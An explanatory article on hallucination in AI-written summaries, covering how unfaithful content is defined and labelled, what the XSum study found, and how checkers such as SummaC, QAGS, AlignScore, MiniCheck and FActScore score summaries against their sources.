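# Checking AI summaries against their sources and steering models away from invented names

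## What counts as hallucinated content in a summary?

When a large language model summarises a document, the result usually reads well but sometimes contains things that were not in the document. Researchers call this hallucination. The term came from computer vision, where it once had a favourable sense, such as filling in missing parts of an image. For text, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided.

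Take an invented source:

> The Leeds clinic treated 40 patients in March. Dr Anna Reed led the trial. Nine patients dropped out.

And a summary of it:

> Dr Anna Reed's trial at the Leeds clinic in England treated 90 patients, said spokesman Mark Hill.

The summary has two or three errors. The clinic treated 40 patients, so "90 patients" contradicts the source. There is no spokesman in the source, so Mark Hill is invented. "In England" is true, because this is the Leeds in Yorkshire, but the source doesn't include that location. Researchers still disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition like this is an error.

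### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even where the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world, regardless of what the source contains. "In England" is factual but, under a strict reading of faithfulness, not faithful.

Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy can also conflict. In *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024) use the example of a news item that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as "1988" when the real title is "1989". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that gives "1989" is true but unfaithful, because the model has silently corrected the document.

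Faithfulness is the narrower standard and the easier one to check by program, since it only requires comparing the summary with its source. The word "factual" can be ambiguous in older papers. Ji and colleagues point out that some authors treat the source itself as "the fact", so they use "factual" to mean what others call "faithful".

### Contradicting and added content

Hallucinated content is usually divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic content as content that contradicts the source. Their example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source dates it to 2019. Extrinsic content may be true, but it can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. An example is a remark about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that never mentions them.

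This division corresponds to an older task in language processing, deciding whether one text entails another. A text entails a second text if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction, or neutral when neither holds. Given the clinic report, the model should label "the clinic treated 90 patients" as a contradiction and "Mark Hill is a spokesman" as neutral.

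"In England" comes out as neutral too, which puts a harmless piece of geography in the same class as an invented man. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, separate them by bringing in outside knowledge explicitly. Let $D$ be the source, $E$ the body of world knowledge and $s$ a sentence of the summary, and write $\models$ for "entails":

- Contradicting: $D \models \neg s$. The source rules the sentence out.
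- Fabricated: $D$ entails neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $E$ and $D$ together do not entail $s$ either.
- Out-Dependent: $D$ alone does not entail $s$, but $E$ and $D$ together do.

Knowledge of the language itself does not count as outside knowledge in this scheme, so a paraphrase remains faithful.

### The benign cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that are closer to how a reader would react. Eleven annotators marked every suspect stretch of text in 750 summaries, which ten language models from 2024 had written from 75 short passages. An "unwanted" hallucination is a clear one with no justification, and it may be intrinsic or extrinsic. A "benign" one is just as clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so a reader accepts or even welcomes it. A case is "questionable" when people may disagree about whether there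 is a hallucination at all. The phrase "trial at the Leeds clinic" might be questionable because the source never quite connects Dr Reed's trial to the clinic, though most readers would assume the connection.

| Words in the summary | Usual term | FaithBench label | Label of Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 patients" | intrinsic | unwanted | Contradicting |
| "said spokesman Mark Hill" | extrinsic | unwanted | Fabricated |
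| "in England" | extrinsic | benign | Out-Dependent |

A good deal hangs on whether benign additions count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 48% of its FaithBench summaries, which tied it for third best of the ten models. Once questionable and benign content count as well, the figure is 83% and the model drops to seventh. (These percentages are far higher than for ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked passages on which automatic checkers disagreed.)

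The annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination, found the borderline labels hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.749 on clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third class, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third class and benign merged into consistent. These figures were measured after a round of discussion. When the annotators worked alone, agreement was as low as zero in some cases.

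Ding and colleagues trace much of the trouble to annotation guidelines, which rarely specify how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. In one of their examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest man to wear "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times, which is what the article means to anyone who follows golf but new information to other readers. In another case, the source mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary gives the year as 2014. Every FaithBench annotator marked that sentence as consistent, although the date requires outside knowledge.

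The remedy in VeriGray, a set of 2,044 labelled summary sentences, was to make annotators cite a web page for any sentence that needed one. About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent, so the grey area is not small.

A label of this kind records where the support came from, but whether the addition is acceptable depends on how the summary will be used. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, describe a conversation in which two adults argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is plausible but not stated in the conversation. The researchers call this circumstantial inference and think it may be reasonable in a summary of casual chat. In a summary of a conversation between doctor and patient, the same kind of inference could turn talk of blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes.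 A checker needs a rule for which additions count as benign, but no general rule will suit both settings.

### The XSum study of 2020

Much of this vocabulary comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a Google study that measured how often the summarisers of the time hallucinated. The study used XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built from 226,711 BBC articles for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary (the one a system should imitate) and the rest of the article as the source.

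Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles from the test portion. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in five summaries of each article, four written by neural systems trained on XSum and one the BBC's own sentence. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it, which is a cautious rule. Depending on the system, 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries were hallucinated, 63% to 72% had extrinsic content, and 17% to 20% had intrinsic content. Over 90% of the extrinsic content was false, so very little of it could pass as helpful background.

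The BBC's own sentences were no better: 76.9% contained hallucinated content by the same test. A journalist who puts a name, an age or a place in the opening sentence has no need to repeat it later, so when that sentence is removed, the source lacks the fact even though the journalist did not make it up. Training on such pairs gives a system many thousands of examples in which the summary treated as correct contains facts that the document lacks. Ji and colleagues list this mismatch between source and reference as the main way training data causes hallucination.

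That makes XSum a bad case, and its percentages should not be applied to summaries in general. The other standard news dataset, CNN/DM, pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the bullet-point highlights published alongside them, merged into one summary (*XL-Sum*, 2021). According to *Newsroom* (2018), these highlights lean strongly towards copying. Narayan and colleagues found that about 17% of the words in the highlights did not occur in the article, compared with 36% for XSum. Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucination on XSum implied hallucination on datasets with longer summaries too, because longer texts are harder to model. The odd way XSum was created is a reason to doubt that inference.

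The scale of the problem went unnoticed earlier because the standard score for summaries, ROUGE, ignores the source and counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. One system, given an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The first name, the party and the result were all wrong, yet the sentence scored 45.7 on ROUGE's single-word measure, well above that system's average of 30.0, because most of its other words matched the reference. ROUGE can even reward an unsupported detail. The reference, the BBC's own summary, included the year 2016, which the article doesn't mention, so a system that added the same year gained a matching word.

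Across the whole sample, ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. An entailment model that compared the summary directly with the article did much better, at 0.43, though that is still only moderate. Maynez and colleagues note that a system could easily game this measure by copying the first sentence of the source, which the source always entails.

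Later models make a different mix of errors. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 hallucinated statements from CNN/DM summaries by the more reliable of fourteen models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They classed 83% as intrinsic and 17% as extrinsic, and one small model produced 11 of the 17 extrinsic ones. These models were following a prompt and had no XSum-style training, which probably explains a good part of the reversal.

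Different definitions also partly explain why VeriGray's results look like the opposite of those from Ravichander and colleagues. In VeriGray, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful, and most of those (12% of all sentences) were labeled Fabricated, with few labeled Contradicting. Ravichander and colleagues, following Maynez, count any misuse of source material as intrinsic, even if it doesn't contradict the source. For example, one sentence in VeriGray has a golfer "tying the record" with two holes-in-one, when the record in the article was for five by all the players that day. Ding and colleagues label it Fabricated, but it would be intrinsic under the Maynez definition. Percentages for "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking how each paper defined the terms.

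### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$, the temperature, sets how strongly the probabilities favour the tokens with the highest logits. Suppose the model has written "said spokesman" and the next token can only be "Mark", with a logit of 2, "John", with 1, or "Peter", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the probability of "Mark" rises to about 0.87.

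Decoding means choosing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the text is complete. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates, so the output varies from run to run.

Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each, and retains those whose tokens have the highest combined probability. It can find sentences that greedy decoding misses. If the most likely first token has probability 0.6 but its best continuation has only 0.3, their combined probability is 0.18, whereas a first token at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 gives 0.36. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, which have something like a single correct output.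 *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

All three procedures rely only on probability, and a probable token can still be unsupported by the source. In the example, "Mark", "John" and "Peter" are equally bad because the clinic report has no spokesman. Once the model has written "said spokesman", any name it adds will be invented, so the useful time to intervene is a token or two earlier.

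### Scores for checkers

A checker is any program that scores whether a source supports an output. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed, is a better way to grade a checker than plain accuracy, because most summaries may be fine. If 10 summaries in 100 are bad, a checker that passes all 100 has 90% plain accuracy even though it catches no bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%, the same as guessing. A checker that catches 6 of the 10 bad summaries and passes 81 of the 90 good ones gets 75%. The best checker scored 62% on FaithBench's hard cases.

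Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off, a score beyond which the checker calls a summary bad, but AUROC (AUC in some papers) does not. AUROC is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen bad item as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two bad summaries have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones have 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that the checker ranks summaries well, but someone still has to pick the cut-off, and a poor choice can mislabel summaries even when the ranking is good.

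## How does a trained checker compare a summary with its source?

Most trained checkers rely on an entailment model. The source is the premise, a sentence of the summary is the hypothesis, and the model gives its three labels probabilities that add up to 1. For "The clinic treated 90 patients", a good model might return 0.03 for entailment, 0.95 for contradiction and 0.02 for neutral if the source gives a different number. The checker usually keeps only the entailment probability as its score, so a sentence with an invented spokesman scores about as low as one with a wrong number, which is appropriate because a summary should contain neither.

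Two difficulties have shaped most designs since 2019. The standard training data for entailment consists of pairs of short, tidy sentences, which are very different from a news article and its summary. A source can also be far longer than a model can process at once.

### Why early entailment models transferred badly

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested five entailment models on sentences from CNN/DM summaries. They collected 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content, and counted how often each model failed to score the correct one higher. Guessing would fail half the time. The best model failed in 32.4% of cases and human readers in 16.1%.

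One source sentence reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary said the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly every word of the summary appears in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on this overlap, a shortcut that other researchers had already documented. They also suspect that the training data was too different from newswire. Some of the models were trained on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and others on the broader MultiNLI.

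### FactCC and artificial errors

There were too few labelled examples of real summary errors to train a checker on. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to collect more through crowdsourcing, but found the workers' labels too unreliable. They instead used rules to generate errors and trained a checker called FactCC on them.

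The procedure picks a random sentence from a source and keeps it as a correct example. It makes a second correct example by translating the sentence into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back again, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. Other rules then damage the sentence. Applied to "The Leeds clinic treated 40 patients in March", they work like this:

- The number swap replaces a number or date with another from the same source: "The Leeds clinic treated nine patients in March."
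- The entity swap does the same with names, and makes no distinction between people, places and institutions: "The Anna Reed clinic treated 40 patients in March."
- The pronoun swap changes "his" to "your", for example, so it has nothing to work on here.
- The negation rule adds "not" to an auxiliary verb such as "was", and this sentence has none.

A last step randomly repeats or deletes words in the training sentences, so the checker learns to tolerate clumsy text. The rules produced 1,003,355 examples from CNN/DM articles, about half of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues used these examples to train BERT, a small language model, to label one sentence at a time against the whole article. A second version also highlighted the relevant words in both texts. Crowdworkers took an average of 178 seconds to check a sentence with the highlights, compared with 225 seconds without them.

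The training data has a weakness because every false name or number in it occurs somewhere in the source, so the rules could never produce "Mark Hill" or "90 patients". Yet content from outside the source was the more common kind of error in the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's own mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as rules. FactCC also checks each summary sentence alone, so it misses errors that arise between sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

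### SummaC: score every pair of sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, went back to ordinary entailment models but had them compare single sentences instead of whole texts. In their opening example, an entailment model gives a 0.91 probability that a document entails its three-sentence summary, even though the summary's last sentence is false. When the same model compares single sentences, the false one never scores above 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

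The method splits the source into sentences $d_1, \dots, d_M$ and the summary into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$. The entailment model scores every pair, giving a table of $M \times N$ probabilities $E(d_i, s_j)$. For each summary sentence the method keeps the highest score, because one supporting source sentence is enough. It then averages over the summary sentences:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i}\,E(d_i, s_j)$$

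Suppose a longer summary of the clinic report reads "Dr Anna Reed ran the trial. Nine patients left early. The Leeds clinic treated 90 patients." An entailment model might produce these (invented) scores:

| Source sentence | "Dr Anna Reed ran the trial." | "Nine patients left early." | "The Leeds clinic treated 90 patients." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Leeds clinic treated 40 patients in March. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
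| Dr Anna Reed led the trial. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nine patients dropped out. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| **Highest score** | **0.97** | **0.95** | **0.04** |

The average of the bottom row is 0.65. Without the false sentence it would be 0.96, so one error noticeably lowers the score of a summary this short. In a longer summary, averaging can hide the error. If nine sentences score 0.96 and one false sentence scores 0.04, the average is 0.87. A two-sentence summary with no errors, whose careful paraphrases score only 0.9 and 0.7, averages 0.80, so the checker would rank it below the flawed summary.

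Taking the lowest score instead of the average would fix this example, giving the summary 0.04 instead of 0.7. But it did slightly worse on Laban and colleagues' benchmark, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8% against 72.1% for the average. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) also found that averaging ranked summaries better, although the minimum did better on F1, which combines the share of bad summaries caught with the share of alarms that were right. Averaging probably helps because entailment models sometimes give a true sentence a very low score. The minimum applies that mistake to the whole summary, whereas the average dilutes it. Anyone who needs to find a single false sentence can skip combining the scores and look at the bottom row of the table.

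The maximum has a similar problem because it depends on a single score. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version, SummaC-Conv, that uses the whole column. It counts how many of a summary sentence's scores fall into each of 50 equal bins from 0 to 1. With five bins, the column for "Dr Anna Reed ran the trial" would become 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the column for the false sentence would become 3, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small trained layer turns the counts into one score per sentence, and these scores are averaged as before. The layer has so few weights that 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples were enough to train it. SummaC-Conv was a little more accurate, at 74.4%, but its low scores are harder to trace back to a particular sentence.

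#### How much did the splitting help?

Laban and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the size of the text given to the models. That can't be the full explanation, because Falke and colleagues had already scored single sentences with the same formula, which takes the maximum and then the average. The choice of entailment model seems to have mattered at least as much. One of the models Falke and colleagues had tried, trained on SNLI, reached only 56.9% with the SummaC formula. A newer and larger model reached 72.1% after training on MultiNLI and VitaminC, a dataset of nearly identical passages that differ in whether they support a claim.

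Splitting the text raised the balanced accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI alone from 56.4% to 70.3%. The model also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting therefore partly compensates for a model that handles long text badly.

It also works less well when a summary merges several source sentences, as summaries often do. Kryściński and colleagues had pointed this out when they chose to compare each summary sentence with the entire article. "Dr Reed's trial lost nine of its 40 patients" is a fair summary of the clinic report, but no single sentence of the report entails it, so every score in its column could be low. Using two neighbouring source sentences at a time helps when the facts are next to each other.

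### Checking by question and answer

Another family of checkers answers the same questions from the summary and from the source, then compares the answers. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes one called QAGS. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary. One language model writes questions that these phrases answer, and a filter drops duplicates and questions that a second model can't answer. The second model then answers the 20 most probable questions from each text.

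QAGS compares the two answers by the words they share. Its measure, also called F1, combines the share of words in the first answer that occur in the second with the share of words in the second that occur in the first. For the original summary of the clinic report, four of the questions might come out as follows:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
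| How many patients did the trial treat? | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Who was the spokesman? | Mark Hill | (no answer) | 0 |
| Who led the trial? | Anna Reed | Dr Anna Reed | 0.8 |
| Which clinic treated the patients? | Leeds clinic in England | Leeds clinic | 0.67 |

The summary's score is the average, 0.37. The table also shows which words lowered it, which a single entailment score for the whole sentence would not do. But counting words is crude, because a missing "Dr" lowers the score in the same way as the unsupported "in England".

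The method can catch a name that is in the source but in the wrong role. In one example, a summary of a rugby league report credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. The report mentions Sinfield, but the answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" based on the report is Joel Moon.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested which components of this kind of checker mattered. Their version answers each question from the source and compares that answer directly with the phrase picked from the summary. It discards any question that the summary itself can't answer, since the question is probably badly written. It also uses a trained model, instead of the word count, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

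The quality of the model that answers the questions made little difference, but changing the model that writes them lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to as low as 67.0%. The best question writer produced long, clumsy questions that stayed close to the summary's wording, and these were easier to answer than fluent ones. Asking only about named entities did even worse, at 66.4%, because summaries averaged about three named entities but more than ten noun phrases.

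Scoring a question zero when the source had no answer also mattered. If a summary uses a real name in the wrong context, a model that must always answer may pick that same name as the likeliest phrase. But the zero rule can also penalize correct sentences. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would perform two shows, and the summary read "The band will perform two shows." The answering model found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?", so the sentence scored zero.

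SummaC-Conv got that sentence right but got another wrong that QAFactEval got right. Fabbri and colleagues combined the two methods, which raised accuracy slightly, from 77.8% for QAFactEval alone to 79.5%. The main argument against the question-based approach is that it is slow. Laban and colleagues timed two older question-based checkers at 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

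### AlignScore: many tasks, one model

By 2023, researchers had shifted much of their effort from the scoring formula to the training data. AlignScore (Zha and colleagues, 2023) learned from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. Each example becomes a context, a claim and a label for whether the two agree. To check a summary, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores. SummaC uses the same formula, but AlignScore's larger chunks can include facts that are a few sentences apart.

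Some of AlignScore's training data was mislabelled. Question-answering datasets contain few wrong answers, so its training procedure generated more by masking the right answer in a passage and having a language model guess it. Many of the guesses were correct or nearly correct but were still labelled as false.

The finished model was also unreliable on names and numbers. Given a passage about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, it scored a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.965. It scored a claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 ft high at 0.98, but the score fell to 0.02 when Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed the comma from "2,000".

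LIM-RA was trained on about a tenth of AlignScore's training data, after cleaning, plus examples in which a language model had altered names and numbers or merely rewritten them ("100" as "one hundred"). It gave "Mari Louze" 0.44 and "2000 ft" 0.86, and outperformed AlignScore on average across four benchmarks. Much of the improvement comes from the choice of starting model, an entailment model that scored 82.1 (AUROC as a percentage) before any of this training, compared with 83.2 for AlignScore and 86.4 for LIM-RA.

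### MiniCheck: training data from GPT-4

FactCC's rules could only alter a sentence that already existed. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang and colleagues, describes a way to write harder examples, in which the checker has to combine several sentences and verify every fact in a claim. The first of its two procedures starts from a claim and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts. One might be "The trial treated 40 patients."
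2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The trial had two groups of equal size" and "The first group had 20 patients."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words but never draws the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. Without the size of the first group, nothing in the document establishes that there were 40 patients. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't imply the missing fact anyway, and the procedure discards the document if they do.
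5. The procedure combines the facts into shorter claims and pairs these with the same documents. A shorter claim that omits the unsupported fact counts as supported.

A claim with $n$ facts can yield up to $2n$ incomplete documents and $2^n - 1$ different claims. The same claim appears with a document that supports it and with a very similar one that doesn't, so matching words, the shortcut that made the early models fail, is of little help in telling the two apart.

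Documents written this way can be unnatural, so the second procedure starts from real ones. It cuts a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. The procedure then deletes one source sentence at a time and tests whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary sentence. It also tests each summary sentence against the other two parts of the document, which may repeat the same information in different words.

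The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing entailment dataset and trained three small models. The best, with 770 million parameters, roughly matched GPT-4 on their benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost. AlignScore was trained on more than a hundred times as many examples.

MiniCheck labels each whole sentence as supported or unsupported and doesn't distinguish contradicted content from invented content. It labels the original clinic summary unsupported without showing whether the problem is the number or the spokesman. It also checks each sentence without the surrounding ones, so "It treated 90 patients" may first need rewriting with the clinic's name in place of "It".

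A third source of training data is real summaries labelled by a large model. *Evaluation & Hallucination Detection for Abstractive Summaries* describes TrueTeacher, a project in which a model with 540 billion parameters labelled 1.4 million summaries written by smaller models. A checker with 11 billion parameters, trained on those labels and ordinary entailment data, outperformed the larger model. Real summaries contain the mistakes that summarisers actually make, which FactCC's rules and MiniCheck's procedures may not reproduce. But any errors the large model makes in labelling end up in the training data.

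### Vectara's HHEM

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. The open version is small, with about 110 million parameters, and consists of the language model FLAN-T5-base with a classifier on top, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. MiniCheck's best model is a larger one from the FLAN-T5 family.

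HHEM takes a source paired with an output and has two labels, "hallucinated" and "consistent". It returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher means better supported. The model card, Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, pairs the source "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" with the output "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The two contain exactly the same words, but HHEM scores the pair at 0.05. The Fraser example suggests that the models of 2019 would have struggled with this pair, though one sample is weak evidence of how HHEM performs in general.

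The open model is attractive because it needs little computing power. Vectara says it uses under 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. The company keeps a stronger version for paying customers. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* states that this version, HHEM-2.3, produces the scores for the company's public ranking of language models. Outsiders therefore cannot run the model behind the ranking themselves.

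### Long sources

Many entailment models are set up for about 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The simplest way to handle a longer source is to cut it off. Faujdar and Kadvani tested this by giving an entailment model only the first 800 characters of each news article, although half of the articles were longer than 3,458 characters. The checker did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.567. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised this to 0.629, but at 3,200 it fell to 0.577 because the text exceeded the length the model was configured for. Splitting the whole article into chunks and scoring them as SummaC does gave 0.683, but required about twenty times as many runs of the model.

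For a book chapter or a court judgment, scoring every pair becomes expensive. A source of 1,000 sentences and a summary of ten make 10,000 pairs. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a shortcut that they take from earlier work by Bishop and colleagues. A small model turns every sentence, in both source and summary, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence $s_j$, the program finds the $K$ source sentences with the most similar numbers. It adds the $w$ sentences before and after each one, which makes $K$ short passages $p_{j,1}, \dots, p_{j,K}$. Any checker $\mathcal{M}$ can then score the summary sentence against each passage, and the highest score counts:

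$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathcal{M}(s_j, p_{j,k})$$

The summary's score is the average over all its sentences. With $K = 5$, the 10,000 comparisons shrink to 50. The neighbouring sentences supply context, such as the name that "she" refers to.

The method assumes that one passage holds all the evidence. Suppose a long version of the clinic report gives the intake of 40 patients on page 2 and the nine dropouts on page 30. "Nearly a quarter of the patients dropped out" is correct, since 9 out of 40 is 22.5%, but neither passage entails it alone. Taking the maximum score keeps only the better passage and doesn't combine the evidence from both. Widening the passages by a few sentences doesn't help when the facts are 28 pages apart. The search can also miss the evidence if the source words it very differently from the summary, and the checker will then mark a true sentence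 as unsupported.

Mujahid and colleagues found that wider passages made scores more stable in some subject areas. Checkers became less reliable on summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Such sentences are common in summaries of long documents, where one sentence may condense a whole chapter.

Processing more text in a single pass avoids some of this. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) describes checkers trained on data labelled mostly by people to take in up to 2,048 tokens without splitting. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much larger successor to the original MiniCheck models, accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for a long report. Mujahid and colleagues described it in 2025 as the highest-ranked checker on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten existing datasets. In their own tests, however, none of the six checkers,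 including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was consistently reliable on long sources.

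## How do language models judge summaries claim by claim?

A program can find which part of a sentence is wrong by breaking the summary into single claims and having a general language model check each one. Researchers call a model that does this kind of checking an LLM judge.

### Splitting a summary into claims

The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit: ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. For a text $y$ with a list of facts $A_y$ and a trusted source $C$, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

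$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

To check a summary, $C$ is simply the document. The clinic summary might split like this:

| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Dr Anna Reed led a trial. | Yes |
| The trial took place at the Leeds clinic. | Probably, though the source never quite connects them |
| The Leeds clinic is in England. | No, although it is true |
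| The trial treated 90 patients. | No, the source gives 40 |
| Mark Hill is a spokesman. | No |
| Mark Hill said the trial treated 90 patients. | No |

A strict judge accepts only the claim about Dr Reed, for a score of 1 in 6, or 17%. A lenient judge also accepts the two claims about place, which gives 50%. If the splitter had merged the two claims about Mark Hill, the lenient score would rise to 60% with no change to the summary. Every claim has the same weight, so rejecting "in England" lowers the score as much as rejecting the wrong number of patients. Min and colleagues explicitly assume equal weighting, and also that nobody will dispute whether a fact is supported. They chose biographies partly because these fit the assumptions fairly well.

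The formula takes no account of omissions. A summary that read only "Dr Anna Reed led the trial" would score 100%.

Min and colleagues automated the procedure by having one model split the text into facts and another check each fact against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For each of the three systems they studied, the best automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the average score given by people. Verdicts on individual facts were less reliable. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones, which inflated the average score. The smaller model, combined with a second test, made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out. Its average scores are therefore good enough for ranking systems over hundreds of texts, but they don't show whether a particular summary is right.

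*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that takes less compute, for answers written from retrieved documents. In response to one prompt, the model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt lists all the statements alongside the source, and the model gives a short explanation and a yes or no on whether the source supports each one. The score is again the share of statements that are supported.

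In a test on pairs of answers to questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages, the method preferred the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time. ChatGPT matched the annotators 72% of the time when asked to score each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% of the time, about chance, when asked to pick the better answer. The test was easy because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page.

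### What the split can lose

The splitter must replace pronouns with names, because each claim has to make sense on its own. If it replaces "she" with the wrong person's name, the judge checks a claim that isn't in the summary. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a splitter that puts brackets around words it has inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If a sentence is ambiguous even in context, Claimify skips it, which avoids misreading the sentence but leaves it unchecked.

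Splitting a sentence into claims can also easily drop its qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One splitter turns this into several claims, including "France has population of 64.5 million", which changes the meaning by omitting the date and the exclusion. In the clinic example, "All but nine patients stayed in the trial" is a fair summary. If the splitter reduces it to "The patients stayed in the trial", the claim contradicts the source, and the judge will report an error that the summary doesn't contain.

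Dropping a qualifier can also hide an error. If a summary says the clinic treated 40 patients in April and the splitter drops "in April", the remaining claim can pass even if the month is wrong.

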